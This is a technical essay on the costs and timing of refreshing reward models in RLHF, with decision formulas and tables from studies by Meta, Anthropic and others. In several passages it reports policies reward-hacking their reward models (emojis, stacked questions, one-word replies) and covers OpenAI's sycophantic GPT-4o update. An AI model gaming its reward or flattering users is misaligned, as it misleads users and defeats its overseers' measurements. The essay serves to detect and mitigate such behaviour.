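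Labelling companies may not be able to follow a schedule that changes after every check. Lambert notes that buyers have to book raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and that vendors can't always accommodate a delay. A lab could reserve 900 comparisons every four weeks, close to the 4.4 weeks recommended in the running example, and keep a few trained raters of its own for checks that can't wait.

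## Deciding whether to retrain after a check

A check gives a lab an estimate of agreement and perhaps an alarm, but the estimate may be off by several points, and a refresh costs $400,000. The lab can refresh on fixed dates, whatever its checks find. It can instead refresh when measured agreement falls below a set threshold, or forecast the cost of keeping the old reward model and compare it with the price of a new one.

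### Refreshing on fixed dates

Retraining at regular intervals is the usual practice in industry, according to *When to Retrain* (2026), a study of models that make predictions on continuous streams of data. The early published schedules for reward models were weekly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic updated its reward model and policy about once a week. Crowd workers talked to the newest policy and compared its responses, and Anthropic used those comparisons for the next update. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches, over 1.4 million in all. Before each new round of policy training, it collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses to keep the reward model accurate on them.

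Labs have disclosed little since. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year but gives no dates for reward models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account, covering Meta's chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions of the policy between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. In late 2024 it also trained four reward models, each on all the labels collected so far. The last batches used by successive models were 25, 31 and 41 days apart. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with raters on pairs from stored conversations.

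| Latest labels used in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

On average, a reward model trained on a new batch scored about 15 points higher on that batch than its predecessor, which was about a month older. On conversations that raters held with the chatbot themselves, the older model agreed with them 50–55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. This decline is far worse than the running example's 0.1 points a week, and it doesn't look steady. The September model did no worse on December's labels than on October's, so its whole decline came within the first month.

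At the running example's prices, a 15-point gap costs $187,500 a week, and a refresh pays for itself if it postpones that loss by a little over two weeks. The table doesn't show when in the month agreement dropped. New instructions probably didn't cause the drop, because Meta kept its labelling guidelines nearly constant. But the batches may have differed in other ways that users never notice, such as how Meta chose the pairs, so agreement in actual use may have fallen less than the table shows.

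If agreement does fall steadily, the best period follows from the same reasoning as the square-root rule for checks. Let $R$ be the price of a refresh, $g$ the points of agreement lost per week and $v$ the weekly cost of each lost point. After $t$ weeks, the decline is costing $vgt$ a week, which adds up to $vgT^2/2$ over a period of $T$ weeks. Dividing by $T$ gives

$$\text{cost per week} = \frac{R}{T} + \frac{vgT}{2}, \qquad \text{lowest at} \quad T = \sqrt{\frac{2R}{vg}}$$

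In the running example, $2R$ is $800,000 and $vg$ is $1,250, so the best period is about 25 weeks. By then the reward model has fallen 2.5 points to 75.5%, which still counts as working. The lab spends about $31,600 a week, half on refreshes and half on the effects of decline. Waiting for failure at week 40 raises the weekly total to $35,000, and refreshing every four weeks raises it to $102,500.

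By this formula, refreshing weekly at $400,000 a time would be best only if agreement fell by 64 points a week, which is impossible. Anthropic and Meta were already collecting labels continuously to build their datasets, so each retraining presumably cost them little beyond the computing. A lab should therefore exclude from $R$ the cost of any labels it would buy anyway.

The formula also assumes that a new reward model is ready immediately. *When to Retrain* points out that most research assumes this, although the old model keeps running while engineers train and install its replacement. If new labels take six weeks to arrive, as in the small contracts Lambert describes, a lab aiming for week 25 has to order them by week 19.

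*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) proposes replacing periodic retraining with small updates to the reward model and the policy after each batch of comparisons. Retraining more often improves the policy, but each round requires training new models, and the computation becomes burdensome. A lab that uses small updates instead doesn't have to decide when to retrain, but it still needs independent checks because a series of small updates can also go wrong.

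### Refreshing at a measured threshold

A fixed date ignores how fast a particular reward model is declining. Under a threshold policy, the lab checks at regular intervals and refreshes when measured decline passes a set point short of failure. Chen and Yuan apply this policy to their bridges, with an inspection every $t_I$ years and a preventive threshold $\xi_R$. The long-run cost is the expected cost of one bridge's life divided by its expected length:

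$$\text{cost per year} = \frac{P_R\,C_R + P_F\,C_F + N\,C_I}{\text{expected life}}$$

A preventive replacement costs $C_R$, a replacement after failure costs $C_F$, and an inspection costs $C_I$. $P_R$ is the probability that the owner replaces the bridge before it fails, $P_F$ is the probability that it fails first, and $N$ is the average number of inspections in its life. $P_R$, $P_F$, $N$ and the expected life all depend on $t_I$ and $\xi_R$. A reward model's failure stays hidden until a check finds it, so $C_F$ is the cost of a refresh plus $50,000 for each week the failure goes undetected. The lab also pays for the check that detects it.

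A bridge's owner has to choose the inspection interval and the replacement threshold together, because more frequent inspections allow a lower threshold. If inspections are rare, a bridge can go from just above the threshold to failure before the next one, so the threshold has to be well above the point of failure. Chen and Yuan give each bridge a condition score that starts at 100, and they count a bridge as failed at 40. When a replacement costs 100 times as much as an inspection, and a failure costs five times as much as a replacement, the best policy for one bridge is to inspect every 8.5 years and replace at a score of 46. When a replacement costs 200 times as much as an inspection, the best policy is to inspect every 5 years and replace at 44.

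In the running example, suppose the lab wants to refresh at an average loss of 2.5 points. A reward model that is getting worse crosses the threshold, on average, half an interval before the next check and keeps getting worse until then, so the threshold should be lower than 2.5 points. It should be about 2.3 points with checks every 4.4 weeks and about 1.9 with checks every 13 weeks.

The savings from inspections vary. For the three bridges that Chen and Yuan studied in detail, the best threshold policy cost 5%, 18% and 14% less than replacing at a fixed age. The result also depends on the model of decline. When they fitted a different gamma process to the third bridge's data, they found that replacement at a fixed age was better. Six to ten inspections of a bridge can be too few to settle which policy is better, and a lab will usually have fewer checks.

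The saving is doubtful for the running example. Suppose half of a lab's reward models lose 0.05 points a week and the other half lose 0.15, and the lab can't tell them apart in advance. Refreshing them all every 25 weeks still costs $31,600 a week. If the lab could measure agreement perfectly and for free, it would do best to refresh each one when it had lost 2.2 points, which would cost about $27,400 a week. That would save $4,200 a week, but checking every 4.4 weeks costs $4,100 a week. The checks are also imprecise, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so a reward model as good as new would appear to have lost at least 2.2 points about one time in eight. When reward models decline steadily at roughly known rates, refreshing on a fixed schedule does as well as refreshing at a threshold, and the main reason to pay for checks is to find abrupt failures. Thresholds become more valuable if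 rates differ widely between reward models or if checks are cheap.

### Retraining when the data change

Many companies that monitor machine-learning models use a drift detector, which raises an alarm when incoming data or the model's errors change more than chance would explain. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compared retraining after such alarms with monthly retraining, using software that forecasts demand on computer servers. The alarms led to about half as many retrainings. Forecasts improved for some machines and got worse for others.

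A change in the data doesn't mean that retraining is worth its price, a point that *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) makes about time-series models. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a property firm whose pricing model has become wrong about studio apartments while its customers ask only about mansions. Retraining would fix errors that nobody sees. Their method, the Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA), therefore weights each error by how closely it resembles what users are asking. For a user's query $q$ and a set $D$ of freshly labelled examples $x$, the staleness cost is

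$$\psi(q) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \text{similarity}(q, x) \times \text{error}(x)$$

CARA adds this up over all current queries, then subtracts the same sum calculated with the model's original training data. The subtraction matters when users move towards questions that were always hard, because errors then go up but retraining on unchanged data would produce the same model.

One version of CARA retrains when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, and another retrains when the accumulated staleness cost does. Both choose their thresholds by testing many values on past data and keeping the one with the lowest cost. In tests on real data, CARA was more accurate than drift detectors and retrained less often.

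In the running example, the counterpart of the accumulated version is to refresh when the harm done since the last refresh adds up to $400,000, the price of another refresh. If decline is steady, this rule gives the best refresh date whatever the rate of decline, so a lab can follow it by keeping a running total of estimated harm, without forecasting anything.

### Forecasting what a refresh would save

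Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat retraining as a series of decisions. A new labelled dataset arrives in each period, and the operator either retrains or keeps the old model. The aim is to minimise

$$\alpha \times (\text{number of retrainings}) + \sum_{t} (\text{error rate in period } t)$$

The cost ratio $\alpha$ is the cost of retraining once divided by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period. In the running example, a 100% error rate for a week would cost $1.25 million if the cost per percentage point stayed constant, so $\alpha$ is 0.32. Retraining once therefore costs as much as losing one percentage point of accuracy for 32 weeks.

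Regol and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the best number of retrainings. If models trained one period apart never differ by more than $L$ in error rate on the same data, then over $T$ periods the best number is at most $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$. With $L$ at 0.1 points, the square root is about 18, so a lab that will retire its product within 18 weeks shouldn't refresh at all. The limit is loose, since a direct calculation for steady decline shows that even one refresh is worthwhile only if the product has at least about 36 weeks left.

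Their forecaster starts from a record of past models, each tested on data from its own period and every later one. It fits a linear regression that predicts a model's error rate from its training date, the date it will be used, the gap between the two and how much the data have shifted. The regression also covers models that don't exist yet, which is necessary because the benefit of retraining depends on how good the new model will be. The forecaster then estimates a range of total costs for retraining now and for keeping the old model. It recommends retraining if that gives the lower 95th percentile of cost, which guards against bad outcomes from either choice.

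Regol and colleagues tested it on seven datasets, two of them synthetic, with tasks such as predicting flight delays and identifying animals in photographs. Across the range of cost ratios, it had the lowest total cost on six datasets, while CARA was slightly better on flight delays. The next table shows their results for predicting whether electricity prices would rise or fall.

| Method | Retrainings, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Total cost | Retrainings, $\alpha = 0.9$ | Total cost |
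|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift detector | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0.0 | 2.78 |
| Forecaster | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

The drift detector triggered the same number of retrainings at both prices because it ignores cost. The forecaster came close to the ideal number of retrainings when retraining was expensive but recommended less than half the ideal number when it was cheap. Its lead over the next-best method was 18% on the animal photographs and under 0.5% on three other datasets. On the one dataset for which this test is reported, the cost ratio had to be far off before the total cost rose by more than 1%, and overestimating the price of retraining did more harm than underestimating it.

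These results apply only partly to reward models. The datasets came with free, correct labels, while a lab pays $18,000 for a noisy estimate. The experiments counted all classification errors equally, but a reward model's errors matter much more for high-scoring responses. A new reward model also changes the responses it has to score, because the policy trains against it, whereas a flight-delay model doesn't affect the weather. The forecaster in the main experiments had at least seven past periods to learn from, and few labs have retired that many reward models.

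A lab can still prepare for this method by testing its retired reward models on each new batch of labels, as Meta did. Four reward models and four batches give ten results of the kind the forecaster uses. Until a lab has several times that many results, it can make a cruder forecast from its failure rate and its latest check.

### The probability rule

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposes retraining when the probability that the world has changed exceeds the cost of an unnecessary retraining divided by the cost of leaving an outdated model in place. For a reward model, suppose the next scheduled refresh is $w$ weeks away and there will be no other chance to act before then. Refreshing now costs $R$ whether or not the model has failed. Keeping it costs nothing extra if it works and $Lw$ if it has failed, where $L$ is the weekly loss. If $p$ is the probability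 of failure, refreshing is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{R}{Lw}$$

With 26 weeks until the next scheduled refresh, a failed reward model would do $1.3 million of damage, so the threshold is the $400,000 cost of a refresh divided by $1.3 million, or 0.31. With 16 weeks left it is 0.5, and in the last eight weeks an extra refresh can't save money even if the lab is certain the model has failed. These figures assume that the early refresh is added to the schedule. If the lab can instead restart its calendar after a refresh, acting early only brings later refreshes forward. On a 26-week cycle, that costs about $15,400 for each week they move, which is 31% of the $50,000 weekly loss from a failed model, so the threshold stays near 0.31 however many weeks remain.

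The longer a refresh takes, the higher the threshold for retraining. If it takes six weeks, it can prevent only 20 of the 26 weeks of damage, and the threshold rises to 0.40.

The probability of failure comes from combining the failure rate with the check result. When a new reward model has its first check after 4.4 weeks, a failure rate of 2.5% a week gives a 10.4% chance that it has already failed. The check raises an alarm for 80% of failed models and 10% of working ones. After an alarm, the probability of failure is

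$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.104}{0.8 \times 0.104 + 0.1 \times 0.896} = 0.48$$

Without an alarm it is 0.03. This rule therefore justifies a refresh only after an alarm, and even then the reward model is slightly more likely to be working than not.

The lab can make a better decision by considering the number of matches, not just whether the alarm went off. If the only possibilities are 78% and 74% agreement, the probability of failure is 0.16 at 634 matches out of 900, which is just low enough to trigger an alarm but leaves the probability well below the threshold for refreshing. At 620 matches, the probability is 0.63. The break-even point is about 628 matches. A lab that refreshes after every alarm would sometimes spend $400,000 in response to weak evidence of failure.

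Katz recommends doubling and halving each cost to see whether the decision changes. If a failed reward model costs only $25,000 a week, the threshold rises to 0.62 and a single alarm is no longer enough. The decision depends on the figure the lab knows least about. He also suggests assuming a higher chance of change around events such as product launches. If a lab puts the chance of failure at 30% after a major change to its policy, an alarm raises it to 77%.

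If people at a company disagree about how much an outdated model costs, they can still use Katz's rule to work out which costs would justify each choice. By this rule, ignoring the alarm with 26 weeks to go is justified only if failure costs less than about $32,000 a week.

### Paying for a second check

After an alarm, the lab can run another check of 900 comparisons before it commits to a refresh. Suppose the second check's errors are independent of the first's and it causes no delay. It raises an alarm with a probability of 44%, and the chance of failure then rises to 88%, so the lab refreshes. Otherwise the chance falls to 17%, below the threshold of 0.31, and the lab keeps the reward model. The expected cost is

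$$18{,}000 + 0.437 \times 400{,}000 + 0.096 \times 1{,}300{,}000 \approx 318{,}000$$

The last term covers the 9.6% chance that the reward model has failed and the second check misses it. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| Response to the first alarm | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the reward model for 26 weeks | $627,000 |
| Refresh at once | $400,000 |
| Wait for the next scheduled check, 4.4 weeks later | $385,000 |
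| Run a second check at once | $318,000 |

The cost of the third option excludes the price of the check, which the lab would pay anyway. This option still costs more than an immediate second check because a failed reward model does another $220,000 of damage in the meantime.

Each week of delay in the second check adds about $19,000 to the expected cost, so the $82,000 saving over refreshing at once is gone after a little over four weeks. A second check would still be less expensive than a refresh even if half of all second checks merely repeated the first result and the rest were independent, with an expected cost of $368,000. The lab should still use new prompts and different raters, because if a batch of careless labels caused the first alarm, the same raters may well produce another.

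Once the reward model has passed a check, a second check is worth nothing here because the lab would keep the model whatever the result. Even if the second check raised an alarm, the chance of failure would be only 17%.

These calculations cover only one or two steps ahead, treat every failure as equally bad and leave out new failures. Maintenance engineers can avoid these simplifications by using a Markov decision process, which finds the best action for every possible condition of the equipment, given all the choices that will follow. Zhao, Chen and Tang (2025) review this work in *Condition-based maintenance via Markov decision processes*. To use this method, a lab would need to know how likely a reward model is to move from one condition to another, and with only a few past models it would mostly be guessing.

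### Measures short of a refresh

Instead of refreshing the reward model, a lab can train its policy less hard against it, return to an earlier policy, or wait. Whether extra responses are worth building into an automatic system depends on the price of retraining. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) compared a rule whose only options were to retrain or keep the model with a system that could also alert a person or restore an old version. The simpler rule did better on 10 of 13 data streams when retraining was cheap. At a much higher price, the system with more options did better on five. The alternatives are therefore worth considering when a refresh costs $400,000.

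The case for training less hard resembles the case for condition-based production, a term that uit het Broek and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Condition-Based Production for Stochastically Deteriorating Systems* (Drent, Drent and Arts, 2023) studies machines that wear faster the harder they run, such as offshore wind turbines. Owners book maintenance visits far in advance and can't easily bring one forward when a gearbox looks worn. They can slow the turbine down, so that it earns less but is more likely to last until the visit. Drent and colleagues prove that the best policy is to slow down when the machine is close to failure and speed up as the planned service approaches. Across a range of simulated settings, this policy raised profits by an average of 50% over the best constant speed.

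A lab waiting for a labelling contract is in a similar position. Suppose agreement is down to 75% and the new reward model will be ready in 16 weeks. At 0.1 points a week, agreement will reach 74% in ten weeks. To keep it from falling below 74% before the new model is ready, the lab has to slow the decline to about 0.06 points a week. If changes in the policy cause three-quarters of the decline, the lab would have to halve the pace of policy training, since it can't slow changes in its users. Slowing down will probably help less than it does for turbines, whose sensors measure wear continuously.

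Training less hard can mean fewer steps or a stronger penalty on KL divergence. For *Llama 2*, Meta used such a penalty and also tested the policy on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. Bai and colleagues demonstrated another way to choose a stopping point. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and trained a policy against one of them. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that reward model. This method can't reveal errors that both reward models share.

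Meta adopted a limit of this kind after a bad release. The twelfth version of its chatbot policy won 70.7% of comparisons with the previous version when a reward model judged responses to user traffic, but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In a week-long trial, the new version barely changed the share of people using the chatbot and lowered use per active user by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy beyond the range in which the reward model was reliable. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and usage improved again. However, Meta also changed its labelling guidelines and data to reduce the policy's overuse of emojis, so the limit may not be the only reason usage improved.

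Rolling back to an earlier policy is the fastest remedy when the current one is already harming users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. But a rollback doesn't change the reward model, so the problem is likely to return if the lab resumes training with the same rewards.

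Waiting to retrain the reward model is reasonable after a pass, or after an alarm that a second check doesn't confirm. A lab can also pause policy training while it waits. Wasted policy training made up $30,000 of the $50,000 weekly loss described earlier. With a 48% chance that the reward model has failed, pausing saves about $14,500 a week on average, so a lab should pause while it waits for the second check if delaying its product costs less than that.

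## Retraining and testing the new reward model

Once a lab decides to refresh its reward model, it has to choose which comparisons to collect, whether to train on the old ones as well, and whether to restart policy training or continue from the current policy. The lab also needs to test the new reward model before relying on it, since it may be no better than the old one.

### Which comparisons to collect

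The usual advice is to label responses from the current policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for practitioners, recommends doing this every 2,000 training steps but gives no evidence for that figure. It also recommends adding any known exploit to the reward model's training data as an example of a bad response.

Even with fresh pairs, if winning responses contain emojis much more often than losing ones, the reward model will probably learn to reward emojis, even if the raters preferred those responses for other reasons. Nie and colleagues filtered their pairs for Meta's chatbot characters by how much the two responses differed in length and number of emojis. They also tracked how often features like these appeared in winning and losing responses.

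A lab that knows how its policy exploited the old reward model may want comparisons that target those flaws. Baldo and colleagues tried this with their counselling reward model. A language model had listed 20 habits that the policy picked up during training, such as asking several questions at once or explaining the science behind a simple exercise. The researchers then built new pairs from the responses in that training run. In each pair, the preferred response had none of the listed habits and scored above the 75th percentile, while the rejected response to the same prompt had at least one of the habits. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so.

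Test accuracy rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, and the policy still got worse eventually. Most of the flaws it exploited were new. It sometimes answered with a single word such as "Night.", dictated detailed plans, and asked people how an exercise had felt before they had tried it. A few of the old flaws remained, including the stacked questions. The one-word answers may be a side effect of the fix, since most of the flaws on the original list involved saying too much.

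This is weaker evidence against refreshing than it looks, because no psychologist judged the new pairs. The old reward model's scores helped choose the winners and an AI judge identified the losers, so any error that wasn't on the list of known flaws could pass into the new model. Fifteen thousand fresh judgements from psychologists might have worked better. Still, the list was a poor guide to what the policy would exploit next, so a lab should spend most of its money on a broad sample of current responses and only a little on flaws it already knows.

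A developer can also look for flaws in the reward model before its policy finds them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to search for weaknesses in a frozen reward model while a second model learned to recognise responses that exploited them. After training on code, the searching policy became more sycophantic, although it was never rewarded for sycophancy. Raters could label responses from such a search during a refresh, though Beigi and colleagues used theirs to control policy training directly.

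### Whether to keep the old comparisons

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the most systematic test of this choice in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 million or 160 million, and a separate reward model with 7 billion in place of human raters.

In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the simulated rater picked the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on the results, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They did this for four rounds and repeated almost every variant with eight random seeds. To measure quality, they had the simulated rater score the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen prompts.

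One study compared three sets of training data for the reward model: the newest comparisons alone, all comparisons so far, and a sample from every round that was only as large as the newest set. Training on all comparisons worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. All three methods were much better than a single round of training, in which quality collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200.

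By the fourth round, pooling used 4,000 comparisons, while the other two methods used 1,000 each. When limited to 1,000 comparisons, a mix of old and new did slightly better than new ones alone. The old labels were therefore worth about as much as the new ones, and most of pooling's benefit probably came from having four times as many comparisons. It makes sense that old labels stay useful if the policy restarts in each round, because it then passes through its earlier ways of writing again and the reward model has to score those correctly too.

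Wolf and colleagues also tried reusing the old reward models themselves. They averaged the scores of all the reward models so far, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' weights. With the smaller reward models, none of these did clearly better than using the newest one alone. With the larger ones, by the fourth round, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both did almost as well as pooling. Both methods require running every reward model on every response, so a lab that can retrain on all its comparisons has little reason to use them.

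The simulated rater's preferences never changed, so its old labels never went out of date. Real raters may change their minds, or the lab may rewrite its guidelines, and pooling old and new labels would then keep training the reward model on some that are now wrong. Meta's four successive reward models suggest that pooling can work with human raters when the guidelines stay nearly constant. The later models did about as well on old batches as the earlier ones had, and agreement on the full collection of stored conversations rose from 65.2% to 74.6%, partly because only the last model had trained on every batch. A reasonable default is to keep everything, then drop or down-weight the types of comparison where old and new raters disagree.

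### Whether to restart the policy

After refreshing the reward model, engineers can train the policy again from its original starting model or continue from the latest version. Continuing makes use of the computation already spent, which restarting would waste, but it also keeps any bad behavior the policy learned from the old reward model.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, restarting was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the latest version overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Their average quality score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, while policies that restarted improved each round. Long training had also made the continuing policies' outputs less varied, which left later rounds with fewer alternatives to reinforce.

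A compromise is to start each round from a weighted average of the last round's starting and final weights. Results improved steadily but didn't match those from restarting within four rounds, though Wolf and colleagues think they might with more rounds. The method gained a lot from the larger reward model, but it couldn't recover the runs that had overoptimised badly.

The gains from further rounds became small after about three, and some overoptimisation remained after four whatever the researchers did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a theoretical test for when to stop. If another repair leaves the best policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as a chosen reference policy, under idealised assumptions about labels and training. But a lab may never reach that point because, as Wolf and colleagues note, a small change in the reward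 model can change the policy a great deal.

These results may not apply directly to a large lab. The KL penalty was so weak that it took only 0.02 points off the reward at a KL divergence of 200, so the policies could go much further wrong than a lab would normally allow. If a lab stops training early, its latest policy may be good to continue from. A thousand comparisons per round is also very few, and larger reward models narrowed the gaps between methods.

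The simulated rater is a more serious limitation because it both supplied the labels and measured the quality. If a policy learned to exploit its errors, that would have appeared as an improvement in the results. The study therefore tests whether refreshing helps a small reward model imitate a fixed larger one. It can't test what happens when raters are inconsistent, change over time or are persuaded by wrong answers.

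For now, restarting from the beginning is the safer choice when there is any sign that the policy has exploited the old reward model. If that is too expensive, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends going back to the last version of the policy that shows no sign of reward hacking and doubling the KL penalty.

The prompts for policy training need refreshing too. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from recent conversations and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the copy trained on recent prompts increased the breadth of user engagement by 1.6% and its depth by 10.6% relative to the other.

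These prompts can also pass on bad habits, because they contain the chatbot's earlier replies. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the reward model's input, so it could no longer reward them. The policy's average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy was copying the style of the conversations it continued, so no change to the reward model would have fixed the problem.

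### Retraining on reweighted old labels

A lab waiting for new labels can retrain its reward model on the old ones by reweighting them to suit the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues developed an off-policy correction for this. They train the policy for a while, recalculate the weights, retrain the reward model and repeat. After each retraining, they also change the KL penalty to measure the distance from the latest policy instead of the original one.

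A separate reward model compared the policy's summaries with reference summaries. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate rose from 62.9% under standard training to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. With 6.9 billion parameters, it rose from 64.9% to 79.8% in a single run. The gains on a chatbot task were only about three points. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

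Much of this improvement doesn't come from the reweighting, as a further experiment with the smaller policy shows.

| Training method | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Original reward model, KL penalty measured from latest policy | 67.5% |
| Same penalty, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Same penalty, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Changing the penalty accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain. These are single runs, so the one-point gain from the first retraining could be chance. The weights were also nearly equal. To limit noise, Ackermann and colleagues compressed them so strongly that no pair could count for more than about 1.002 times its normal weight. A pair that the policy had become a million times less likely to write lost only 1.4% of its weight. The probability of a whole response can change by far more than a factor of a million,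 so the weights did vary somewhat, but the correction was much weaker than the theory calls for.

The method needs no new labels, and two retrainings lengthened the whole run only from 549 to 653 minutes. The win rate levelled off at about 75% by the fifth stage of training. The method also requires the probability that the original model gave to each old response, which a lab may not have for comparisons it bought or collected from several models. It can't detect changes in people's preferences, so it is best used in the weeks before new labels arrive.

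### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues propose leaving the reward model alone and correcting its scores as flaws appear. Their method, Dynalize, looks for new flaws every five training steps. A large language model reads 32 recent responses, with their scores, and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new penalty at a time, written as a short description of the habit. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list, and the reward becomes

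$$r(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply})$$

The method drops a penalty once the sampled responses no longer trigger it. All this happens without pausing the policy's training.

The next table compares the method with training on the reward model alone. Scores range from 1 to 6 on the counselling benchmark and from 0 to 100 on the fiction benchmark.

| Training method | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Fiction, best | Fiction, final |
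|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the best result and prevented most of the later decline. Without them, more than 90% of counselling replies had at least one of the listed habits by the end, and the average was over four per reply, compared with under two with the penalties. The policy trained with penalties got a lower score from the reward model, as expected if the other policy earned part of its score by exploiting the reward model's flaws.

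The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark, which might have favoured the method. But two other AI judges found gaps at least as large when they rated the same counselling conversations. The method also helped when the policy held longer conversations with a simulated patient, and when Baldo and colleagues used it with their retrained reward model.

Dynalize can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in several responses. Until a penalty took effect, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose just as it did in ordinary training. Checking every response also adds to the cost of training. Baldo and colleagues tested only one task at a time, and their counselling benchmark used simulated patients, so it can't show whether real people would be better off. A flaw will also get through if the AI judge can't recognise it or treats it as a strength. The method doesn't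 give the reward model any new information about what people want, so it can delay a refresh but can't replace one when users or their preferences have changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Changing the rewards can also make a good policy worse. This happened with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and rolled back within days. The updated model flattered users and encouraged them to act on impulse, at a time when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

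In its first account of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second, more detailed account, it explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes, including the new reward based on users' ratings, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

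Thumbs-up ratings have known biases. Nie and colleagues found that Meta's users often gave them at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Users also tended to rate the final answer rather than a useful clarifying question, so a model trained on these ratings favoured long answers over questions. Nie and colleagues did not train their policy directly on predicted ratings, but used them only as an extra score when choosing examples for fine-tuning.

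Before the release, OpenAI's model did well on offline evaluations, including those of its behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and others were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and hadn't asked the testers to look for it. It released the model based on the favourable numbers despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

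OpenAI hasn't said that it retrained its main reward model on new comparisons, so this may not strictly have been a refresh, but the risk is the same. New labels that measure something slightly different from the old ones can change what the policy learns, and a test of user approval will miss the problem if the new labels also reward approval. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good.

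### An acceptance test for the new reward model

The first part of an acceptance test compares the old and new reward models on fresh labels. Both models should score the same pairs of responses, which must not come from either model's training data. Raters only need to judge the pairs on which the models disagree, because the rest can't show which model is better.

In the running example, suppose the new reward model has 78% agreement and the old one 74%, and they choose differently on 20% of pairs. If 10% of labels are wrong, raters will side with the new model on about 58% of these disagreements. Suppose raters judge 175 of them, and the new model passes if they side with it on at least 97. The lab then has a roughly 80% chance of recognising the improvement and a 10% risk of accepting a model that is no better. The labels cost $3,500, while a full check costs $18,000. This test doesn't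 measure the new model's agreement, so the lab still needs a large check as a baseline for later checks.

Testing a reward model on a subjective task takes more labels. Nie and colleagues had three raters judge each pair and trained a reward model on the pairs where all three agreed. When they tested the model against the choice of one randomly picked rater, the training seemed to achieve nothing, with accuracy at 59.01% before and 59.02% after. But on test pairs where all three raters agreed, accuracy rose from 66.84% to 70.86%. A lab can test on unanimous pairs, which leaves out those that raters disagree on, or collect many more single judgements.

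Better agreement doesn't guarantee a better policy, so the second part of the test is to train a trial policy against each reward model, with the same starting model, prompts and number of steps. The trial has to run at least as long as the real training will, because quality can rise for a while before it falls. In the counselling experiment, a short trial could have ended when quality was near its peak and made either reward model look sound.

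Raters then compare the two policies' responses without knowing which policy produced each one. If people truly prefer the new policy's response 55% of the time and 10% of labels are wrong, about 700 comparisons are enough to detect the difference with the same error rates as before. At $20 each, they cost $14,000. The two sets of labels cost $17,500 in total, about 4% of the price of the refresh. Training the trial policies costs extra.

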